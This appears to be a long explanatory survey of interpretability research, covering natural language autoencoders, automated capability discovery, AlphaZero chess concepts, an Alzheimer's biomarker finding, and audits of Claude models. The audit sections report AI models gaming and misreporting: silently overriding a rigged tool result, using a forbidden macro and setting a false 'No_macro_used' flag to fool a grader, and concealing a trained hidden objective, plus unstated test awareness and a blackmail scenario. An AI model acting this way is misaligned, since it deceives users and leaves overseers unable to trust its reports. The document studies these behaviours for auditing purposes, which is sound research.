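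When a model answered correctly, it had already shown that it could do the problem, so the description could at most explain how. An ability it hadn't shown would be more likely to turn up when it answered incorrectly. In those cases, the descriptions mentioned the correct answer 24% of the time for Gemma and 10% for Llama. The models may have considered the right answer and rejected it, but many descriptions listed several numbers, so the right one would sometimes appear by chance.

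Even a coherent description might be a confabulation, meaning that it is fluent and plausible but false. The verbaliser might recover the problem and a likely answer from the activation, then invent the steps between them. Inventing them would be easier when the answer is right, which fits the table. Hu and Greenblatt asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problems alone. A single invented description was usually less useful for rebuilding the activation than the real one, but the best of ten was just as useful.

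They also varied the price of a can in a problem about buying soup. For all three NLAs, always guessing the average activation for these variants gave a smaller error than rebuilding each activation from its description. Changing one number changes the activation very little, but an inspector may need exactly these small differences to follow a calculation. Gemma's NLA did capture some of them, despite its large overall error. Part of the error may also be easy to fix. A later check, reported in the comments on Hu and Greenblatt's post, corrected a constant error in Qwen's reconstructions across different problems. More than three-quarters of the reconstructions were then more accurate than guessing the average, compared with a minority before.

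In the most interesting case, Gemma had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime), and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest of these is 561. Hu and Greenblatt wouldn't have guessed this explanation. When they corrected the description and changed the activation to match, Gemma answered 6.

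Further checks weakened the evidence that inspection had found both the error and an ability the error had blocked. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without the description, and equivalent changes taken from other problems also corrected Gemma 17% of the time. The intervention may simply have disturbed Gemma enough to make it give a different answer.

Activation oracles have a similar problem. Hu and Greenblatt gave one the activations that Qwen3-8B had computed while reading a problem. The oracle could reliably write good reasoning that led to the right answer, but seemingly did so just as often when Qwen3-8B got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had probably reconstructed the problem and solved it itself. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reports that an oracle invented answers when it was asked to predict the result of arithmetic that a model was doing without written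 steps. A tool that is itself a language model can easily make the model it examines look more capable than it is.

Hu and Greenblatt conclude that the NLAs they tested may sometimes reveal unwritten reasoning, but not reliably. They add that these models may do little such reasoning, so even a perfect tool might find little. Better NLAs on stronger models could give a different result.

### Getting one model to test another

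In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) look for unknown abilities without inspecting activations. One language model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject. The same model can fill both roles.

The search starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of the tasks collected so far and writes a new type of task as a computer program, with several examples, instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the subject solves the examples and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the new task with the most similar existing ones and discards it if it isn't new and interesting enough. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, reasoning step by step. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds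 and a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about $0.10 per task. The tasks ranged from Sudoku and debugging to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o unexpectedly solved a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours. Lu and colleagues couldn't find this version online. GPT-4o also failed at some very easy tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

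Lu and colleagues checked the results with human reviewers, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The reviewers judged 21.5% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, but the automatic scoring had accepted about four-fifths of these. Lu and colleagues call this a slight bias towards accepting answers, but it means that many entries in a list of abilities could be unnoticed mistakes. In one of their examples of surprising success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. The object seems to be 7 units tall in the front view but 5 in the side view, so the task may have no correct answer.

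Even with perfect scoring, the search can't find an ability if the scientist never thinks of a task that requires it. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks. Many resembled the earlier ones, but others came from areas that GPT-4o had not explored, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. GPT-4o produced a plausible design. It had presumably been able to do this all along, but it had not come up with such a task in 5,000 rounds of testing itself.

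Repeated runs with the same scientist found similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method describes the subject consistently, but it may also mean that the scientist keeps proposing the same kinds of task. They recommend using several scientists, which should widen the search, though language models trained on similar text may miss some of the same abilities. Each task was also a single instruction and a reply, so the search would miss an ability that appears only over a long conversation.

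The system also cannot distinguish an ability the subject lacks from one the prompt fails to bring out. At 7,000 training steps, Park and colleagues' networks would have failed an ordinary request for a small blue circle, and the search would have recorded a failure. Researchers could still use the list of failures to decide where to try light training or an internal intervention.

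## Has inspection found anything that no human knew?

A language model learns mostly from human writing, so people probably already know most of what it has learned. AlphaZero is a better place to look for knowledge that no human has. This Google DeepMind program became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program still learned many human chess concepts, which probes could read from its activations.

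Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They define superhuman knowledge as either ideas that people lack or new ways of combining ideas that people already have. Most of the concepts they describe seem to be new combinations.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

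AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure then uses the network to explore continuations and chooses one. The search records the line of play it chose and the lines it rejected.

Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a list of factors, *v*, that gives a higher total along the preferred line than along the rejected one:

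*v·zₜ*⁺ ≥ *v·zₜ*⁻ at every step *t*

Here *zₜ*⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *zₜ*⁻ is the activation at the same point in the rejected line. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most entries zero, which keeps irrelevant details out of the concept. Finding this list is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall.

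For example, suppose the activations are (2, 5) and then (3, 6) in the preferred line, and (2, 1) and then (3, 2) in the rejected line. The factors (0, 1) give totals of 5 and 6 against 1 and 2, so they satisfy the conditions. The factors (1, 1) do too, but their sum is 2 instead of 1. The method prefers (0, 1), which leaves out the first number because it is the same in both lines. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the conditions as printed, so the search needs some further rule to exclude it.)

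The researchers reversed the conditions to find plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary.

The researchers chose where to search, though they didn't have to name a concept to search for. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. Anything that explained the disagreement was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training. They also concentrated on two layers where activations varied more across positions from AlphaZero's games than across positions from grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games.

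The search produced many concepts that were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same conditions. They then took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

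The second filter was novelty. The researchers took the main directions in the activations from human games and tried to rebuild *v* from them. They did the same with directions from AlphaZero's games, then compared the errors:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if this score was positive for every number of directions used. The novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

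The teachability filter is more convincing than the novelty filter because it tests whether a concept helps with new positions and includes a comparison with ordinary training. The novelty filter only compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so it could label a plan as new when grandmasters know it but rarely risk it in tournaments.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

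Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. The player then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

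| Grandmaster | Correct before instruction | Correct after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop somewhere else, where it provoked a black pawn to advance and attack it. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the black king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

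Chess players already knew how to provoke a pawn like this. The researchers thought that the sacrifice this prepared might be new, and the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the instruction and two of four afterwards. The instruction didn't seem to teach another concept. A player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on that concept beforehand but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different one afterwards.

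All four players improved, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. The second set of puzzles might also have been easier by chance, or the players might have warmed up.

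A larger sample would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't rule out the other explanations. Ruling those out would require a control group of players who received AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers had made this comparison with the AI student, but the world champions had little time, and the researchers chose to use it to test more concepts.

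The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and they call this statistically significant. But those results, which add up to 11 extra puzzles, give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain may well be real, but the larger standard error makes chance a more plausible explanation.

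The study is good evidence that searching AlphaZero's activations can find plans that some of the world's best players miss. It is weaker evidence that the players learned specific concepts, and weaker still that the concepts were new to everyone. Schut and colleagues admit that, for some positions that share a concept, it isn't immediately clear what they have in common. They call the human test a proof of concept, which seems right.

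The study also doesn't show that looking inside AlphaZero was necessary. People had already learned from its games, for instance by noticing how often it pushed pawns at the edge of the board. Someone could collect positions in which AlphaZero's move differs from a grandmaster's and teach from those. The activations let the researchers group positions by a shared direction, which might make them easier to learn from, but nobody compared the two ways of teaching.

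### Missing labels in biological databases

Researchers have used similar methods on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and on protein language models. They found features that pointed to labels missing from databases.

Suppose a feature is active at one kind of binding site in 500 proteins, and the database labels the site in 499 of them. The curators probably missed the site in the remaining protein. A biologist could check by looking for it in another database, comparing the protein with close relatives or testing it in a laboratory.

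A discovery like this adds a fact about one protein, using a concept that biologists already have. If another database lists the site, somebody already knew about it and only the first database was incomplete. Missing labels are therefore a good test of whether a feature tracks something real, because independent evidence often exists, but they are weak evidence that a model has learned any biology that people haven't. A feature that matched no known label would be more interesting but much harder to check.

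### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, worked with Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, on a model called Pleiades. In January 2026 they said they had found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A biomarker is something doctors can measure, such as a substance in the blood, that indicates a disease.

According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Pleiades is a model with 7 billion weights that learned from human DNA sequences, including fragments that circulate in the blood. Its training data also recorded methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model's activations to train a classifier on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The classifier could detect the disease about as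 well as leading protein-based tests.

To find out what the classifier was using, researchers first trained probes on single DNA fragments and found that the activations accurately encoded both methylation and fragment length. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features affected the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

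To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple classifier from ordinary measurements of fragment length. They calculated seven measurements, such as the average length, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They then repeatedly resampled the training data and kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples. They did the same for methylation and for estimates of which cells the DNA had come from.

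The table shows how well these classifiers did on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random person with Alzheimer's above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
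| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The results for fragment length are promising but very uncertain. The interval for fragment length runs from slightly better than guessing to almost perfect and overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. With only 25 people, the test can't establish that fragment length is the better measurement. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

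Even a reliable difference in fragment length might have nothing to do with the disease. For example, if a clinic handled patients' blood differently from healthy volunteers' blood, the handling might have changed the fragments. The separate group of 25 gives some protection against this, because its samples were collected differently and the people in it were diagnosed differently. But Goodfire says the study can't show whether fragment length reflects Alzheimer's itself or an artefact of the data, and that finding out would take experiments.

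The finding was new in the same way as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to look for tumours, but Goodfire says that nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's. Fragment length was also one of the properties the researchers had chosen to probe for, so looking inside the model persuaded them to take an existing candidate more seriously rather than giving them a new concept. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which is a fair description of a useful function.

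No independent group has confirmed the finding yet. The two companies did the analysis, and Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer on its website, so both have a commercial interest in the result. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. That claim is premature for a result from 25 test subjects. Goodfire says larger studies are under way. If the fragment-length result replicates in several hundred people from different hospitals, it will be a much better example of discovery by inspection.

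### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Inspection can also help people find patterns in large collections of text. The study of headlines that Peng and colleagues cite in support of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and the study's SAE finds features in these embeddings. When a feature predicts engagement, its description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", serves as a hypothesis about what makes people click on a headline.

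The description may fit the feature badly, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much this can matter. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

*S*(description) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

where δ measures how badly the description fits. To calculate δ, take the share of texts with the feature that also fit the description, and the share of texts that fit the description and also have the feature. Subtract the lower of these from 1, then divide by the share of texts that lack the property (using whichever of the feature and the description gives the smaller share).

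Suppose 60% of headlines with a feature do well and 40% of the others do, so *S* for the feature is 0.20. Suppose also that the feature and its description each apply to 5% of headlines. If both shares are 95%, δ is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05, so *S* for the description is at least 0.15. If both shares are 80%, δ is about 0.21 and the formula guarantees nothing. A description can therefore look quite accurate and still miss the difference in success that made the feature interesting.

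Movva and colleagues tried the method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. It was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. An SAE can quickly score every text for every feature, while a language model can only compare a few texts at a time. The researchers say some of the hypotheses about headlines and speeches were missing from earlier detailed studies of the same data.

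One of the hypotheses about speeches shows how a significant result can mislead. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) ran the SAE method on speeches from 2005 to 2007, which produced the hypothesis that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. But the majority party uses this phrase most, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The feature and the correlation were real, but the correlation reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority, so it doesn't hold for Republicans in general.

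Sengupta and colleagues built a rival system that doesn't look inside a model. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis and another tests it, for example by checking whether it still holds after accounting for the party in power. The first agent then revises it. They report that this system produced two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including the SAE method. Data scientists who reviewed the results rejected fewer than 5% of the new system's hypotheses and 20–25% of those from earlier methods.

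The researchers also measured how accurately GPT-4o could predict outcomes from each method's hypotheses. The SAE column gives the better result from two ways of using the SAE hypotheses, and the last column gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it reasoned step by step without any hypotheses.

| Task | Agents | SAE | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which headline gets more engagement | 70.0% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
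| Which party a speaker belongs to | 79.4% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| Whether an argument on Reddit changes someone's mind | 77.5% | 59.2% | 65.0% |

Prompting GPT-4o directly beat the SAE hypotheses on eight of the ten tasks in the study. The comparison is a little unfair to the SAE method, because GPT-4o can predict which headline people will prefer without telling anyone why, and the researchers also had their own system to promote. Still, the result undercuts the idea that inspection is the best way to find new patterns in text. The SAE method still has the advantage of speed, and its problems may be fixable. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts it so that researchers can account for known influences when they select features. They could account for the party in power this way, but only if they thought to include it.

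### Learning about the world and learning about the model

A classifier can rely on the length of DNA fragments to predict Alzheimer's even if the disease doesn't change their length. The lengths might instead reflect how a laboratory stores its blood. Researchers can test whether the classifier relies on length by changing the features and seeing whether its predictions change, but they need new patients to test whether the disease affects length. Learning what the classifier relies on is useful either way, because a hospital shouldn't rely on one that detects how blood was stored.

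The headline study makes a different kind of claim, because its evidence about what people click on comes from records of real readers. It uses the embedding model only to describe the headlines. A finding that surprise attracts clicks would show that the model represents surprise, but not that it had learned that surprise attracts clicks.

Researchers can also apply the same method to the text that models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses an SAE to compare answers from several leading chatbots, and reports that Grok 4, from xAI, was more careful than the others to state its assumptions. A later paper on the same project, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports other differences in style, such as how often models ask users for more context. Nobody had necessarily thought to check for these differences, but they were already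 visible in the answers, and the SAE made them easier to notice.

### Setting a model to work

A model can also produce something new when people give it a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that came from a model. Some of the results may contain errors, particularly those that nobody has written out in a form that a computer can check. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing anything about the activations that produced it. If the proof is correct, they have learned something new about mathematics without using an interpretability tool.

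The agents that Sengupta and colleagues built also produced 25 hypotheses about persuasion that five senior academics reviewed, rating 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. The researchers then worked with a large company to test another hypothesis, about the design of sign-up forms on its website. They randomly showed half the visitors the usual page and the other half a page with a centred form and a soft shadow. The new page got about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. The discovery is modest, but a randomised experiment on thousands of people is a much stronger test than the chess concepts or the Alzheimer's biomarkers have had.

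Inspection is more useful when a model doesn't produce language, because nobody can ask it to explain its output. AlphaZero gives a move and an estimate of who is winning, and the Alzheimer's classifier gives a score.

People can still learn a lot from such a model's outputs. In 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier program from the same company, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished him and the commentators. Players still discuss the move, and they could study it without looking inside the program. Researchers could also test the Alzheimer's classifier by changing its inputs, for instance by giving it shorter fragments, but they would have to suspect that length mattered before they tried this. The SAE ranked features by their effect on the predictions before anyone had settled on length, although somebody still had to recognise what the top nine had in common. Goodfire didn't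 report how much a systematic search of the inputs would have found.

The chess study also suggests what to do with a concept that has no name. Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters their concepts through examples, without having to describe them. If researchers found the feature behind the beehive network's predictions, they could play beekeepers recordings in which it was strong and others in which it was weak, then ask them to predict which of a new set of colonies would die. They could compare these beekeepers with others who had practised on random recordings. This would be a better test than the chess puzzles, where the right answer was whatever AlphaZero had played, because the beekeepers' predictions could be checked against which colonies actually survived the winter.

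## What have audits found that the auditors were not looking for?

Goodfire's researchers inspected a classifier because they knew it could detect Alzheimer's disease and wanted to find out how. Similarly, people who audit language models for unwanted behaviour often start because a model has done something strange and they want to know why. Inspection may suggest a cause they hadn't considered, but they already knew there was a problem. A tool that revealed a problem they had no reason to suspect would be more impressive.

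### An English message answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. This was visible in the model's outputs, but Anthropic's auditors couldn't tell why it happened. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe in most detail, vodka came up in a conversation about self-harm, which might seem to explain the Russian reply.

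The auditors used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, so the word couldn't have caused those mentions. They also suggested that the model represented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

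They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The language the model would eventually use came up persistently, long before the switch. Other foreign languages hardly came up, so the NLA wasn't mentioning languages at random.

The clues in the messages seemed too slight to explain this, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. Late in training, developers give a model examples of prompts with suitable replies. If somebody had translated some Russian prompts into English but left the replies in Russian, a model could predict those replies better by looking for signs that a prompt was originally Russian. The researchers later found training data with this fault.

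This is good evidence for their explanation, because the explanation predicted something specific that they could check without the NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether those examples caused the behaviour.

It is less clear that the auditors needed the NLA. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the language switching to two older Claude models without giving its cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses. Opus 4.1 suggested the faulty translations as its first guess in nine runs and among its first three guesses in all ten. Opus 4.5 suggested them as its first guess in three runs and among its first three in six. Neither model could have remembered the answer, because their training data predated the NLA study.

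The people who wrote the description knew the cause, which may have affected what they included. Even so, an auditor could probably have got the idea by asking a chatbot. The NLA's advantage was that it favoured one hypothesis, while the chatbot offered several, with no evidence from inside the model for choosing between them.

### A rigged calculator and a false label

Automated tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour also showed that it sometimes ignored the output of a tool it had just used. In one test, a user asked it to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The user would presumably have thought the answer came from the tool.

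The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the sum, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. This supports the claim that the model calculated the answer in advance, but the claim that it hadn't planned to deceive still depends mainly on the NLA. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both suggested the early calculation as their first guess in every attempt.

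In a third case, Opus 4.6's written reasoning kept arriving at 24, but the model kept giving 48 as its answer. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer from its training data, and they used the NLA to investigate that suspicion.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is harder to judge. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, shorthand commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing, has a section on unstated awareness of graders.

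Anyone who compared the script with the instructions could have seen the macro and the false label. The descriptions added a motive that wasn't in the script. The motive could matter to an auditor, since a label left behind by mistake would be much less worrying than one meant to deceive. But a motive is much harder to confirm than a fault in training examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested similar reasoning in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it standing instructions with a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. With the formula, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions.

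The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers carried a penalty. They used the NLA's reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after the addition of a random vector, which suggests that what the NLA described affected the answer. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

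### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Developers often test a model's behaviour in invented situations. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. Auditors therefore already knew about this "evaluation awareness" and wanted to know whether models also suspected tests without saying so. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

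To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model graded the descriptions, and one reference to a test was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions themselves and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

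The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test. It voiced this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks.

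For comparison, it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude and 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude to write code. Both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations, so these flags weren't random mistakes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these figures are useful for comparing evaluations but aren't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary, and it affects the result. Suppose every description has the same independent chance, *q*, of mentioning a test. The chance of flagging a transcript is then

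1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

This comes to about 5% if *q* is 0.1%, and about 26% if *q* is 0.6%. The rate for SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from fewer than one description in a hundred. Reading 100 tokens from each transcript would raise the rates even if the model stayed the same.

The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model says so openly. In the blackmail test, the model stated this suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged. The replies ran to thousands of tokens and the statement took up only a few, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss it.

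Two experiments checked whether the model's measured awareness of being tested responded to changes that should affect it. In one, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same for all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. In the other, they adjusted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose in all six evaluations when they strengthened this direction and fell when they weakened it.

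These results show that the measurements respond to something relevant, but they don't establish what the model believed. The verbaliser might recover traces of an exam question from an activation and work out for itself that the text is a test. A more realistic prompt would also give the verbaliser fewer clues. Some of the descriptions that counted named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a familiar kind of programming problem without having the kind of suspicion that would lead it to think Anthropic had invented Kyle.

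An easier alternative would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might then connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, or might not answer honestly. They accept that a probe could avoid both problems. A probe would suit this purpose because the auditors already know which property they want to detect.

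### A model with a planted objective

Auditors rarely have a known answer to check their findings against. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created one for their 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret objective. The model tried to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which developers use in place of people to score a language model's answers during training. It did this even when users wouldn't want it to.

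The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

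The original experiment left five preferences unrewarded in later training to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only a collection of habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Later training made the Llama model act more often on the rewarded preferences and also on five unrewarded ones, which suggests that it had learned the broader objective.

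Four teams of people investigated the original model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task before NLAs depended crucially on access to the training data. Interpretability tools had helped auditors succeed by leading them from the model's odd habits to the training documents that explained them.

Some black-box methods also revealed the secret occasionally. One was to have the model continue a text that described an assistant with strange habits and ended just before naming the cause. This revealed something about reward models' preferences in 11.4% of attempts. The same method almost never worked on a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to withstand questioning.

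In July 2025, Anthropic gave the task to language-model agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Running many at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search engine for the training data. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

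In this earlier work, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped agents only if its own training data included the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the SAE was a complicated way to search those documents, so in 2026 they trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that didn't mention the study.

Agents with the NLA and no access to the training data found the objective in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE, which had no feature for what linked the model's habits, didn't reliably help. These figures aren't comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the agents ran on a different model with different software.

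In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations behind the reply, some of which described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The agent therefore started from odd behaviour, as the auditors did with the Russian replies, and used the NLA to explain it. Agents didn't find significantly more odd habits with the NLA than without it. The NLA's descriptions did sometimes mention reward models in response to questions as general as "What is your hidden goal?", when no odd habit had prompted the search. But the agents already knew from their instructions that the model was misaligned and that its habits shared a cause.

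This is the best controlled evidence that an NLA can bring out a connection that nobody supplied to it, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. It might have detected signs of chocolate in an activation and supplied the rest itself, although NLAs at a later layer did not mention the link, which counts somewhat against this. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change could only have helped agents with tools like the NLA.

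Sheshadri and colleagues' replication also gives a reason not to dismiss SAEs. In one trained on ordinary conversations, they found a feature that was active both on the documents about the invented study and when their model gave needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. But they already knew which habits to look for, and in the original Llama model the feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry. They aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer.

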